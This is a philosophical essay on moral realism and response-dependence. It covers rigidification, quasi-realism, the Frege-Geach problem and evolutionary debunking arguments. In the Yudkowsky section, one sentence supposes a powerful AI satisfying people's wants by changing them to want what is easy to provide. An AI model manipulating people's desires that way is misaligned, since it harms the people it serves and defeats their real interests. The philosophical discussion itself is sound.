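On Street's theory, the villagers in Desert B need not all have reason to share water with travellers. One villager may refuse because he wrongly believes that travellers carry disease. Another may be angry at the people who once turned him away from a well, and sincerely think that nobody should treat a stranger like that, without ever connecting this with what he does at home. Both probably have reason to share, and are mistaken by their own values. But a villager who imagines the traveller's death perfectly and still prefers to water his goats may have no reason to share, unless he fears revenge or cares about his reputation.

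If Korsgaard's argument works, this villager is wrong too, because valuing his goats commits him to valuing his own humanity and then the traveller's. If it fails, the nurse and the merchant can still condemn him from their own standpoints, and Hopster can call the duty of fair sharing objective because it follows from values as different as theirs. The villager could agree that it follows from their values but object that it does not follow from his.

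## Whether right and wrong would change if our feelings changed

The people who condemn the goat owner in Desert B might have had different feelings. Suppose a change in the atmosphere altered everyone's emotions, so that people who saw a man kick a dog felt the approval they now feel when someone rescues one. The kick would hurt the dog as much as before, and most people think it would be just as wrong. But if kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it, it seems it would stop being wrong if we stopped disapproving.

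Asking whether right and wrong would change if our feelings changed is a test for any theory that ties morality to feelings. The feelings in question are those of the people judging an act, such as kicking a dog, not the dog's. If dogs came to enjoy being kicked, almost everyone would be willing to say that kicking them was all right, and so could someone who believes in fixed principles.

*Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* compares wrongness with some properties that clearly depend on us. Brownies would not be sweet if our taste were different, lions would not be frightening if we were not disposed to fear them, and driving through a red light would not be wrong if our conventions were different. These claims all sound fine, but most people reject the claim that torturing people for pleasure might not be wrong if our moral sentiments were different, even though "might not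 be" is weaker than "would not be".

Idealising the people who judge does not obviously help, because they could be calm and well informed and still have strange feelings. Koons quotes a worry that Lewis raised about his own theory. Even in ideal conditions, we might have been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze above everything else, and it seems wrong that this would have made them valuable.

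A defender of such theories could accept that right and wrong would change if our feelings changed. López de Sa (2006) urges people who lack the intuition that values are flexible in this way to revise their view of what their intuitions are. Most defenders would rather keep the link with feelings but avoid this implication.

### Fixing the standard by our actual feelings

A theory can tie moral standards to our feelings, yet keep those standards fixed if our feelings change, by adding the word "actually". Wiggins and Lewis both consider theories on which the good things are those that we, with the dispositions we actually have, respond to in the right way. Philosophers call this rigidification. It is like marking a child's height on a door frame, where the mark's position depends on her height that day but doesn't change when she grows.

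The table shows how this affects whether kicking dogs is wrong. The rows differ in whose responses set the standard, and the columns differ in where the act takes place.

| | Someone kicks a dog in the actual world | Someone kicks a dog in a world where everyone approves |
|---|---|---|
| **The people in the world of the act set the standard** | Wrong | Not wrong |
| **We, as we actually are, set the standard** | Wrong | Wrong |

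The unwelcome implication appears only in the top right-hand cell. A theorist who rigidifies uses the bottom row, where we judge the imaginary kick by the feelings we have now, so the imaginary people's approval is irrelevant.

A theory that bases moral standards on people's feelings has to specify a time as well as a possible world. Thompson (2006), in *Moral Value, Response-Dependence, and Rigid Designation*, observes that slavery was immoral even when many people thought it permissible, and that it would remain so even if everybody came to accept it in the future. Since that future could be our own, the theory has to base the standard on the feelings that actual people have now. Thompson does not treat the example as enough to establish realism, since he thinks that views on which moral properties are thoroughly mind-independent also have familiar problems.

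Fixing the moral standard by the feelings of a particular time creates another difficulty. In 1700, a plantation owner could have fixed it by the feelings of his own circle and concluded that slavery would remain permissible even if later generations came to hate it. We think he would have been wrong, but rigidification alone does not explain why our date is better than his. A theorist could say that the planter was biased or had never properly imagined a slave's life. That may be true, but then idealisation explains why he was wrong, and rigidification adds nothing.

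### Does the fixed standard still depend on us?

Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, argues that rigidification turns a response-dependence theory into a form of objectivism. He begins with a theory on which an act is wrong if the agent's own society would disapprove of it at the time. This theory has what he calls the problem of "depraved reactions", because a society could make torture for fun permissible by approving of it. He thinks such a theory is less implausible if we only want to assess agents from their own point of view, but it seems crazy as an account of what is wrong given all the facts.

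Rigidification removes the problem by holding the responses constant, but then whether an act is wrong can vary only with the act's features. Suppose that, in suitable conditions, we actually disapprove of all and only those acts that fail to produce as much happiness as possible. On the rigidified theory, those acts are wrong in every possible world, even worlds where people's feelings are quite different. Vallentyne concludes that wrongness is then just the failure to produce as much happiness as possible, a property that our feelings pick out but are not part of.

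He compares this with water. We may pick out water as the stuff that has the same chemical structure as the clear liquid we drink. It doesn't follow that being water has anything to do with drinking. If people drank something else, water would still be H2O.

We probably disapprove of acts for several reasons, such as their causing pain or involving deception. Vallentyne's argument then implies that wrongness is the property of having at least one of those features. This may be an untidy property, but he gives the example of having a mass of two kilograms or a velocity of twenty kilometres per hour, which is objective even though scientists would have little use for it.

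A more doubtful assumption is that two properties are identical if nothing could have one without the other. Every figure with three straight sides has three angles, and vice versa, but having three sides and having three angles might seem to be different properties. Vallentyne admits that his assumption fails on some ways of understanding properties. He sets these aside because he is interested in what acts are like, regardless of how people think about them.

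Spencer Smith distinguishes what being blameworthy is from what makes a person blameworthy. One could likewise object to Vallentyne that failing to produce enough happiness makes an act wrong but is not what wrongness is. A theorist who says this can rigidify and still hold that for an act to be wrong is for it to be one that we, as we actually are, would disapprove of.

Vallentyne and this theorist would agree about which acts are wrong in every possible world. They would disagree only about whether a full account of wrongness has to mention our attitudes, and so about whether the rigidified theory passes Cuneo's strict test for stance-independence. I think Vallentyne is right about whether moral facts would change if our attitudes did, but this doesn't settle whether those facts are partly facts about our attitudes. Lewis, after all, regarded his own rigidified theory as subjectivist.

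### Another people's feelings

Rigidification is also suspiciously easy, because the people in the imaginary world can do it too. If they draw up the same table, they will enter "Not wrong" in both cells of the row "We, as we actually are, set the standard". They can then claim that kicking dogs would be permissible even if everyone came to disapprove of it. They have applied our method to their own feelings, and nothing in the method shows that they have less right to use it than we do.

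Lewis was not satisfied with rigidification either. In a passage Koons quotes, he wrote that it seems "more to hinder the expression of our worry than to make it go away".

We can still express the worry by asking what follows if it turns out that we are wrong about how we feel in the actual world, instead of imagining a world in which we feel differently. Suppose psychologists discovered that nearly everyone, when calm and fully informed, approves of kicking dogs, and that we disapprove only because we are confused. A rigidified theory then implies that kicking dogs has been permissible all along. This seems about as bad as the implication that rigidification was supposed to block.

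Vallentyne acknowledges that if the speaker's society fixes the moral standard, moral words work like "I", "here" and "now", so "Abortion is wrong" can mean different things when people in different worlds or at different times say it. He mentions, but does not explore, the possibility of avoiding this by permanently tying the word "wrong" to the feelings of the people who first used it. That would keep the meaning constant, but it is hard to see why those people's feelings should set the standard for everyone else.

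Rigidification also does not answer the question "Who are 'we'?", which Lewis lists among those his theory raises. Fixing the standard by actual people's feelings gives a clear result only if those people would agree in ideal conditions, and Koons doubts that they would.

### Morality as a fixed computation

In essays from 2008, Yudkowsky defended a view with a similar structure. He thinks that when humans ask what is right, they are asking a particular question about life, happiness, freedom, fairness and many other things, and how these weigh against each other. The question has an answer, as a long calculation does. People may not have worked it out, but it doesn't change when they make a mistake or lose interest. Humans care about this question because of how they evolved and grew up, and other creatures might care about a different one.

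On Yudkowsky's view, a drug that made everybody enjoy murder would not make murder right. It would make people care about a question other than what is right. This matters to him partly because a powerful AI that aimed to give people whatever they wanted could succeed by changing them to want something easy to provide.

He imagines a species devoted to sorting pebbles into heaps. They accept heaps of seven or thirteen pebbles and are appalled by heaps of eight. A human observer can see that they care about prime numbers, although they have no such concept. They can be mistaken by their own standard. A heap of 91 may look correct to them until someone divides it into seven heaps of thirteen.

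Yudkowsky would say that the pebble-sorters are interested in what is prime, so they do not disagree with us about what is right. Both sides could agree that 91 isn't prime. If the pebble-sorters asked why they should care about human happiness, he could give them reasons, but only reasons that matter to creatures like us. He doesn't think this should trouble us, because when we ask whether we should go on caring about happiness, we use our own standards, and by those standards we should.

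The pebble-sorters could defend their heaps in the same way. We can easily accept this about pebbles because the sorters' question is so unlike a moral one. It is harder to accept about people who care about a slightly different mixture of happiness, loyalty and fairness, and who use their word "right" to decide who gets water and whom to punish. Koons describes a similar response, on which aliens with very different feelings practise "schmorality" rather than morality. We and they could then only talk past each other. Yet it certainly seems that we would be arguing with them, and for this reason *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* counts dispositional theories of value among the targets of Horgan and Timmons's argument.

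### Ovals

Stephen Yablo's distinction between response-dependent and response-enabled properties clarifies how feelings could matter to morality without being what makes actions wrong. His example is the word "oval". Roughly, a thing is oval if its shape would look egg-shaped to us, with our eyesight as it actually is.

Oval shapes have an exact mathematical description, but it would be extremely complicated, and mathematicians would have no reason to pick out those shapes if human beings did not see them as alike. *Are There A Posteriori Conceptual Necessities?* discusses Yablo's claim that certain curves called cassinis are ovals. The claim is necessarily true and follows from what "oval" means, but one has to look at the curves, or at least imagine how they look, to find this out.

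Suppose that our eyesight changed so that eggs looked square. Eggs would still be oval, because they would have kept their shape. *Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* draws the contrast with sweetness in roughly this way:

- A thing is sweet in a world w if and only if people in w would find it sweet in good conditions.
- A thing is oval in a world w if and only if it has a shape that people in the actual world find egg-shaped in good conditions.

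Sweetness is response-dependent, so which things are sweet varies across possible worlds with people's taste. Being oval is only response-enabled. Our responses let us notice and name a group of shapes, but a thing's shape alone determines whether it is oval.

The article argues that wrongness is response-enabled too. Like Prinz, it starts from the variety of wrong acts, and it holds that our emotions help make them stand out as similar. But kicking a dog is wrong because it hurts the dog, and this would be so even if we felt nothing. A person without moral feelings would never have thought to group wrong acts together on his own, but he could learn which acts are wrong by studying what the rest of us condemn, much as a blind mathematician could learn which shapes are oval.

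This account explains why it seems right to consult our feelings when we want to know whether something is wrong, and why we do not think changing our feelings would change the answer. According to the article, the account is compatible with robust moral realism.

This view has the same logical form as rigidification, because both depend on the word "actual", so the complaint about other peoples applies again. Creatures with different eyes might have a word "schmoval" for a different group of shapes. That causes no conflict, because both groups can exist and nobody has to choose between them. But if other creatures have a word "schmrong" that guides their conduct as "wrong" guides ours, we may have to decide whether they can go on kicking our dogs. The article also accepts that wrongness, like being oval, is not a natural grouping apart from our interest in it. A naturalist like Boyd, who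 thinks goodness is a real kind held together by its causes, would disagree.

The linguistic evidence is also less clear than it first appears. The article admits that in some contexts people may want to say that brownies would still be sweet if our taste were different, because they would still contain sugar. If so, perhaps people can use "sweet" either way, and perhaps "wrong" too. But it is hard to find a context in which "If we liked it, torture would be fine" sounds right, so a difference between the two words still needs explaining.

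### Expressing disapproval

Expressivists deny that moral claims are about anyone's feelings. On their view, a woman who says that kicking dogs is wrong expresses her disapproval without reporting it, much as "Ouch!" expresses pain without stating that anyone is in pain. Her claim is not about her disapproval, so it does not imply that kicking dogs would stop being wrong if she stopped disapproving of it.

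This view has a well-known problem with logic, which philosophers call the Frege-Geach problem after Gottlob Frege and Peter Geach. Consider this argument:

1. Refusing water to a dying traveller is wrong.
2. If refusing water to a dying traveller is wrong, then paying a guard to refuse it is wrong.
3. So paying a guard to refuse it is wrong.

The argument is plainly valid. But someone who asserts the second premise need not disapprove of refusing water. The man from Desert B could accept it, since he thinks neither act is wrong. So the words "refusing water to a dying traveller is wrong" apparently express disapproval in the first premise but not in the second. If the meaning of "wrong" is the disapproval it expresses, the word changes meaning between the premises, and the argument fails for the same reason as "Money is in the bank, and the bank is under water, so money is under water."

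The problem extends beyond conditionals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that moral sentences, like "The cat is brown", can also appear in questions and in reports of what someone believes. It calls such evidence a major and perhaps insurmountable challenge for a view like Ayer's.

The British philosopher Simon Blackburn once proposed that the second premise expresses an attitude to a combination of attitudes. Someone who asserts it disapproves of anyone who disapproves of refusing water but not of paying a guard to refuse it. A person who accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion therefore has a combination of attitudes that she disapproves of. On this account, her fault looks like a failure to live up to her principles, but she seems to have contradicted herself.

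Gibbard's version compares moral judgments to plans. Accepting the first premise rules out any complete plan that allows refusing water, and accepting the second rules out any that forbids refusing water but allows paying the guard. Every remaining plan forbids paying him, which is the conclusion. This account gets the logic right, but it assumes that planning to do something and planning not to do it are inconsistent in the same way as a belief and its denial. The assumption is natural, since nobody can carry out both plans, but the hard question is still whether an expressivist can explain this inconsistency instead of just assuming it.

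### Blackburn's quasi-realism

Blackburn calls his project quasi-realism. He wants to show that people who begin with only attitudes can still say most of what realists say, including that moral claims are true and that what is wrong doesn't depend on what we think.

*Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* quotes what Blackburn wrote in 1981 about kicking dogs. He treats "If we had different attitudes, it would not be wrong to kick dogs" as a moral claim. Somebody who says this expresses the view that our reaction is what makes kicking dogs wrong, which Blackburn calls an "absurd moral view". Like everyone else, he thinks kicking dogs is wrong because it hurts them. So he rejects the claim on moral grounds, and he can sincerely say that kicking dogs would be wrong even if we all approved of it. In saying so, he expresses his present disapproval of kicking dogs in any circumstances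 where it would hurt them, including those in which people approve of it.

The article objects that one could say the same about the sweetness of brownies. In an ordinary sense, sugar makes brownies sweet, not our reaction to them. A pastry chef who wants sweeter brownies adds sugar rather than trying to change the customers' sense of taste. Yet we accept that brownies would not be sweet if our sense of taste were different. So Blackburn seems to need some further explanation of why wrongness differs from sweetness.

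He could answer that we use the words for different purposes. We call brownies sweet mostly to tell people what they will enjoy, which is no use to people who taste things differently. We call kicking dogs wrong to stop people from doing it, and the people who enjoy it are the ones who most need stopping. I think this is a good answer, but it explains why it suits us to talk this way, not whether what we say is true.

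Quasi-realism also deals better than rigidification with people whose feelings differ from ours. On Blackburn's view, opposed attitudes are enough for a disagreement, so if the dog-kickers say that kicking dogs is fine, he does not have to say that they mean something else by "fine". He can also reject the claim that they have an equal right to their view, because that sounds like another moral claim.

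### Could I be completely wrong?

A quasi-realist must also make sense of the thought "I might be wrong". According to Blackburn, a person who thinks this fears that some improvement, such as learning more or being less selfish, would change her mind. The quasi-realist can't explain the thought as a fear that one's attitudes fail to match the moral facts, because her account of moral judgment does not begin with such facts.

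This works well for most mistakes, but a moral view might be wrong even if it would survive every change its holder could regard as an improvement. Egan calls this a fundamental mistake and argues, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, that a quasi-realist can attribute such mistakes to other people but not to herself. She can say that the goat owner's view is wrong even though it would survive everything he counts as an improvement, because she only needs to disagree with him. To say the same of her own view, she would have to suppose both that it would survive every improvement and that some improvement would overturn it. So she seems to have a guarantee against fundamental mistakes that nobody else has.

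*Gibbardian Humility* (2014) describes the charge as one of smugness and suggests that we can weaken it by thinking about what kind of vice smugness is. A quasi-realist can certainly be humble in practice, listening to critics and expecting to change her mind about many things. But this doesn't answer Egan's objection, which concerns what she can coherently think.

*I Might be Fundamentally Mistaken* replies more directly that Egan wrongly treats Blackburn's explanation as the only one open to a quasi-realist. If a quasi-realist could explain in general what it is to think that something might be so, she could explain her doubts about herself in the same way as her doubts about others, without mentioning improvements. This seems the right place to look for an answer. Until someone provides such an explanation, the realist has an advantage, because she can make sense of the thought that her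 deepest convictions might not match the facts.

Rigidified theories have a similar problem. If wrong acts are those that we, as we actually are, would disapprove of in ideal conditions, then our views in those conditions cannot be mistaken, though the dog-kickers' considered view can be. This guarantees that a whole people's views are right, rather than one person's, which makes the guarantee less smug for any individual but no easier to justify.

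### What is left for realists to say?

If quasi-realism succeeded completely, a quasi-realist would say that it is true that cruelty is wrong, that this is a fact, that people can know it, and that cruelty would be wrong whatever anyone felt. A realist says the same things, so it is hard to say what the two would disagree about.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* proposes that quasi-realists, unlike realists, deny that moral facts explain anything. For example, Railton, a realist, thinks that injustice helps to explain unrest. A quasi-realist would attribute the unrest to hunger and humiliation, and people's belief that their society is unjust to their feelings about these things. This test separates Blackburn from Railton, but it is less useful for separating Blackburn from Parfit or Scanlon, who count as realists but do not rest their case on moral facts causing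 events.

Realists start with the moral fact that cruelty is wrong, and think people who judge it to be wrong are correct because their judgment represents that fact. Quasi-realists start with the judgment, which they explain as an attitude, and then explain why people with such attitudes find it useful to talk about facts. This difference seems real, but it is between theories of moral thought and language. It may not lead to any disagreement about whether cruelty would be wrong if we liked it.

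Kramer (2017), in *There's Nothing Quasi About Quasi-Realism*, distinguishes quasi-realism from expressivism and treats quasi-realism as moral realism, understood as a moral doctrine. On this view, the claim that kicking dogs would be wrong even if we approved of it is an ethical claim that one can defend by talking about dogs. A person can then accept everything Blackburn says about kicking dogs without accepting his account of what moral language expresses.

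This would be a relief to people who mainly want to go on condemning cruelty, but it would disappoint anyone who hoped that the independence of morality would give us some support from outside our moral views. The dog-kickers would defend their own moral views with as much conviction, by appealing to those same views.

### If Desert A changed its mind

Suppose the people of Desert A gradually came to approve of refusing water to travellers. If each community's present feelings set its standard, their duty to share would disappear, even though travellers would be just as thirsty. If the feelings they had before the change set the standard, or determined what "wrong" refers to, they would still have the duty and would violate it by refusing.

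The people of Desert B could fix their standard by their own feelings, and conclude that refusing would be right even if they came to pity travellers. Both deserts are in the same world, so the word "actually" does not specify which desert's feelings set the standard.

An expressivist from Desert A can say that refusing water is wrong in both deserts and would be wrong whatever anyone there felt about it. When the man from Desert B denies this, he really disagrees with her. But expressivism cannot settle which of them is right, because it is a theory of what moral words express, and anyone who says which of them is right is taking a side in their moral argument.

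## What evolution and moral disagreement show

Evolution and upbringing helped shape the moral views of the woman from Desert A and the man from Desert B. Their distant ancestors survived partly by caring for their children and returning favours. One of them grew up among people who shared water, the other among people who refused it. Some philosophers think histories like these give reason to doubt attitude-independent moral truth. One argument starts from evolution and would apply even if everyone agreed about morality. Another starts from the differences between societies.

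If I find out that my thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees, I lose my reason to think the room is at 20 degrees, although it may be. A debunking argument tries to show that a belief lacks support in the same way, because its causes have no connection with its truth.

### How selection shaped our values

The best-known debunking argument about morality comes from Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She begins with judgments that people accept almost everywhere, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should treat well those who have treated us well. Creatures could conceivably regard a favour as a reason to hurt the person who did it, but they would have left few descendants, which helps to explain why we don't think like that.

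Street thinks our ancestors inherited basic tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, as a bird feels a pull to feed its chicks. These tendencies are much older than language, and they have influenced the judgments we now put into words. She does not claim that people inherit the judgments themselves. Whether someone accepts that one ought to return favours, for example, probably depends more on upbringing than on genes. But our considered moral views would presumably have been very different if we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own and whose females soon accept the killers as mates.

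She admits that the evolutionary details are speculative and that culture and reasoning have also shaped our values. Her argument requires only that selection had a very large influence, even if indirect. Realists then have to say whether this influence had any relation to the moral truth.

### If selection had no relation to the truth

Suppose natural selection shaped our values without any relation to which values are true. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but we shouldn't expect to. Creatures could hold any of a vast number of value systems, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if selection had given us mostly true values.

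Street argues that reflection may not correct evolution's influence on our values. She agrees that people have thought about their values for thousands of years and given some of them up, and that this has made a great difference. But we can only assess a value judgment by relying on others, so if most of the judgments we began with were wrong, making them consistent need not bring us closer to the truth.

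The ability to recognise moral truths may be a by-product of something else that evolution gave us, just as people can do astrophysics although nobody thinks that selection favoured astrophysicists. Street answers that astrophysics extends a basic ability to learn about our physical surroundings, which was obviously useful. If moral knowledge extends a basic ability to recognise attitude-independent values, we need to know where that basic ability came from. She thinks it is too specialised to have arisen by accident, and compares the idea that it did to supposing that the human eye was a by-product of selection for something unrelated.

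The comparison with the eye may be too strong, because general intelligence is enough to notice that two of our principles conflict or that a distinction between people is arbitrary. But reasoning needs premises, and a realist still has to explain how we came to have any true moral premises.

### If selection tracked the truth

The alternative, which Street calls the tracking account, is that selection favoured people who could recognise moral truths. She quotes Parfit's suggestion that our ability to respond to reasons might have helped us the way speed helped cheetahs and long necks helped giraffes. She treats the account as a scientific hypothesis that has to compete with others.

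Street prefers what she calls the adaptive link account. On this account, moral judgments link circumstances to useful responses, much as a Venus flytrap closes when an insect lands on it or a hand pulls back from a hot surface. Someone who judges that a favour is a reason to return it is more likely to return it, and so to receive more favours. The judgment helps because of what it leads people to do, whether or not it is true.

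The adaptive link account makes fewer assumptions, since it explains our judgments without moral truths. It also explains more clearly why the judgments were useful. Noticing a fire is useful because fires burn. But most animals would gain nothing from detecting very low-frequency electromagnetic waves, and the sensory organs needed to do so would use energy. Non-natural moral facts cannot physically harm anyone, so it is hard to see why detecting them would have helped anyone to survive.

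The adaptive link account also explains judgments we now think are mistaken. People have a strong tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, which would have directed their help towards relatives and people likely to help them in return. Someone who thinks outsiders matter just as much cannot explain this tendency by saying that selection made us aware of the truth.

*Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015) argues that the three main objections to a tracking relation are flawed, so realists can resist Street's dilemma. Tracking is most plausible if moral facts are natural facts. If goodness is, as Boyd proposes, a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, our ancestors had strong reason to notice where to find those things, such as food and friendship.

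However, Street asks how a naturalist knows that goodness is that cluster. Naturalists normally test such claims against the moral judgments they are surest of, and those are among the judgments that selection has influenced. Knowing that friends help in an emergency was useful, but knowing which natural property goodness is would not have helped anyone escape a predator. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) discusses Timothy Williamson's 2025 reply to this criticism and argues that even if we know many mind-independent truths about what we ought to do, that knowledge does not settle what to do.

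### A common cause

Several realists think a third factor connects evolution with moral truth without either causing the other. Hot weather connects ice-cream sales with drownings in a similar way. Both rise in summer because heat makes people buy ice cream and go swimming.

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, says the strongest form of the epistemological challenge to realism is to explain why our normative beliefs correlate with independent normative truths. His explanation assumes that survival is generally good. Selection led our ancestors to value things that helped them survive, and if survival is good, those things tend to be good. Their beliefs would then tend to be true even though they never detected any moral facts.

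Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, argues from pleasure and pain. Evolution made people enjoy food, sex, company and their children's welfare, because those who enjoyed these things pursued them harder. People then came to judge these things good because they were pleasant. If pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, being pleasant also made these things good, so it is no coincidence that people judged them correctly.

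Skarsaune also considers the possibility that pleasure is not usually good or pain is not usually bad. In that case, a great many of our beliefs are false anyway, including the belief that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin. Realists can then accept that we are hopelessly wrong, because that would be true. So Skarsaune thinks realists can answer Street whether or not pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad.

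Street had anticipated an appeal to pain. If pain is just a kind of sensation, a drug could make a patient with a broken leg enjoy it, and it seems implausible that the sensation would still be bad for him. But if a sensation counts as pain only when the person who has it reacts against it, Street thinks its badness depends on an attitude. Skarsaune replies that realists such as Parfit and Thomas Nagel never meant to deny this. They think that someone in pain is mistaken to judge that it isn't bad, but they don't claim that pain would be bad if nobody minded it. This reply seems fair, since a realist utilitarian can likewise accept that our duties depend on what people enjoy.

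The bigger difficulty is that the reply covers so little of morality. Skarsaune assumes that pain is bad for the person who suffers it, which gives that person a reason to avoid it. The goat owner in Desert B could agree, and drink from his well when thirsty, without thinking that the traveller's thirst gave him any reason to help. Skarsaune accepts that some evolved tendencies, such as returning favours and preferring one's own group, do not obviously come from pleasure or pain, but he considers them weaker. Christians are taught to do good to their enemies, for example, and many people reject the idea that outsiders matter less.

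Erik Wielenberg's third factor is more directly moral. Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* explains that he appeals to mental faculties, such as reason, which evolved because they were useful. If anyone has rights, creatures with these faculties do, and the same faculties let them believe that they have rights. This would explain why such a belief tends to be true. It does less to explain which rights people have, and the traveller and the owner of the well may disagree about which rights they have.

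### Does the reply assume its conclusion?

All of these replies rely on an evaluative claim about survival, pleasure or rights. Street's argument is meant to cast doubt on all our evaluative beliefs, so using one of them in reply can look like cheating.

The creatures who evolved more like lions might approve of killing stepchildren and think it is good to spread one's own bloodline. Their philosophers could then argue that selection made them approve of the killings because the killings spread the killer's bloodline, and conclude that their moral beliefs are reliable. This argument has the same form as Enoch's, and its premise that spreading one's bloodline is good may seem just as obvious to them as Enoch's premise does to him.

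A realist can answer that nobody can defend a whole way of forming beliefs without relying on it somewhere. For example, we use our eyes to read the evidence that our eyes are reliable. If such reliance is never allowed, the debunking argument threatens far more than morality. This answer has some force, but tests that rely on eyesight can still reveal its faults, as when people discover that they are colour-blind. The lion people's values, by contrast, pass their own test too easily. The third-factor reply shows that realists can consistently accept evolution if our values are roughly right, but it gives little independent reason to think they are.

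Whether realists need an independent reason depends partly on what it takes to undermine a belief. Klenk (2017) argues in *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat Due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?* that Andrew Moon's version of the reply works only if we accept externalism about defeaters. A defeater is something that takes away a person's justification for a belief. Roughly, an externalist thinks that whether someone has a defeater can depend on facts she cannot check from her own point of view, such as whether her belief came from a reliable source. On that view, we might keep our justification while the lion people lost theirs, even though neither group could tell whether it had kept its justification.

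### What it costs to escape

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, points out that these arguments presuppose that values are objective. If moral truth depends on our attitudes, we should expect our attitudes to be a fair guide to it. Street's own constructivism avoids the debunking argument for this reason. On her view, we evolved to think that breaking a bone is bad, and this judgment is true because it survives scrutiny in the light of our other values.

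Street thinks that Railton's account of what is good for a person also escapes her argument, because she doesn't regard it as realist. Suppose Ann would want a long life if she were fully informed. If her attitudes changed enough, she would no longer want one even with full information, and on Railton's account a long life would no longer be good for her. Railton says that facts about a person explain what she would want if she were fully informed, but if the relevant facts are mostly about Ann's attitudes, what is good for her would still change with those attitudes.

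A theory that avoids Street's evolutionary argument against realism must accept that moral truth depends on our ancestry. Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that if people grew up in the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. On Street's theory, these females would have reason to kill their brothers if that judgment fitted with the rest of their values. Rigidifying the standard, or tying it to the values we actually have, would not make such a theory realist in Street's sense, because people raised like hive-bees could tie their standard to their own values in the same way.

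Theories based on needs can offer a different explanation. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* describes Copp as one of the realists who respond to debunking arguments with an alternative evolutionary hypothesis. Copp thinks that the moral code that best serves a society's needs determines what is right. If societies did better when their members' moral beliefs helped to meet the society's needs, those beliefs would tend to resemble that code, even if people did not recognise the connection.

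This makes moral truth less dependent on feelings, but the connection is loose. Natural selection favours leaving more descendants, and a tribe might do that by wiping out a neighbour it could have lived with in peace.

### Tracking facts about cooperation

Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser defend a partial version of tracking in "Evolution and Moral Realism" (2017). They propose that moral facts are facts about cooperation and the conditions and practices that support or undermine it. Our ancestors depended on each other for food, defence and help with children, so they benefited from knowing which ways of sharing kept partners willing to cooperate and which conduct drove them away.

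This answers part of Street's challenge. Suppose a hunter judges that it is wrong to keep most of the meat. On the adaptive link account, the judgment helps him because it makes him share. Sterelny and Fraser can add that sharing helps because greed destroys cooperation, and on their view this kind of fact makes the judgment true. The truth of such judgments then helps explain why people who made them did well.

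Sterelny and Fraser do not think this vindicates morality as a whole. Moral thinking has had other functions, including showing loyalty and binding a group together, and beliefs that serve those functions may not track any facts. A moral code might be like sailors' weather lore, which can mix reliable observations with superstitions. Kitcher explains moral truth in terms of progress, but Sterelny and Fraser can say that some moral beliefs were already true because they were accurate about cooperation.

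Their proposal is most convincing about fairness between people who need each other, and less convincing about how to treat someone who will never be able to return a favour. Cooperation can also serve terrible ends. We can't work out whether a gang of raiders should attack a village from the rules that keep the gang together. A defender of the proposal could appeal to wider cooperation that includes the village, but would then need a reason to prefer it, and the raiders may do better without it.

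Mogensen (2014) criticises debunking arguments that rely on moral facts having no role in natural selection. He argues that evidence about evolution can undermine our moral beliefs by showing that they reflect arbitrary accidents of our descent. On this view, the lion people trouble us as a foreign society might, because they began from different values and we cannot easily show that ours are better.

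### Mackie's argument from relativity

Real societies disagree too, and J. L. Mackie used this to argue for error theory in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). He accepted that disagreement alone doesn't prove there is nothing to be right about, since scientists also disagree. But scientific disagreements often arise because people draw different conclusions from incomplete evidence, whereas he thought moral disagreements mostly arise from different ways of life. In his example, people approve of monogamy because they live in a monogamous society, not the other way round.

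His argument from relativity goes roughly as follows:

1. Moral codes differ from one society and period to another.
2. People's ways of life explain these differences better than the hypothesis that everyone perceives objective moral facts, most of them badly.
3. So we have some reason to doubt that there are such facts.

Mackie's argument, unlike Street's, depends on how much people actually disagree. Street concludes that if there were attitude-independent moral facts, we would have no reason to think we knew them, while Mackie concludes that we do not need such facts to explain moral beliefs.

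The usual reply is that a fixed principle, such as the rescue principle, leads to different rules in a desert and beside a river. People who share a principle may also act differently because their factual beliefs differ. A court that executed a woman for witchcraft might have agreed with us about murder, but falsely believed that she had killed her neighbours by magic. Herodotus tells how the Persian king Darius asked some Greeks what he would have to pay them to eat their dead fathers. They refused at any price. He then asked the Callatiae, who ate their dead, what they would take to burn their fathers' bodies, and they were equally horrified. Both peoples may have agreed that one should honour the dead.

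Mackie objected to this reply that certain practices usually just strike people as right or shocking, without their having applied a general principle to their circumstances. The Greeks may not have begun with a principle about honouring the dead, and a philosopher who attributes one to them may be making their views look more systematic than they were. Still, people can follow a principle they have never stated, as they follow rules of grammar.

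### Disagreements that are harder to explain away

The philosopher Richard Brandt looked for a moral disagreement that did not depend on different circumstances or factual beliefs. In the 1940s he studied the Hopi of Arizona, whose children sometimes caught birds, tied strings to them and played with them roughly until they died. Adults saw little wrong with this. Brandt asked whether they thought birds felt no pain or would be compensated in an afterlife, but he found no such belief that could explain their attitude. He concluded that their basic values probably differed from those of people who condemned the game. He may have missed a belief that nobody thought to mention, but we cannot just assume that he did.

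In another case, from the United States, the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett sent employers letters from an invented job applicant. In one version, the applicant had killed a man who slept with his fiancée and then boasted about it. Employers in the South and West tended to reply more sympathetically than employers in the North, but not when the applicant's crime was theft. Cohen and Nisbett trace these attitudes to herding communities, where thieves could easily drive off a family's animals and a reputation for violence helped to deter them. The employers were not protecting herds, so their circumstances do not justify the difference. Mackie's explanation fits this case well if we add that attitudes can outlive the way of life that produced them.

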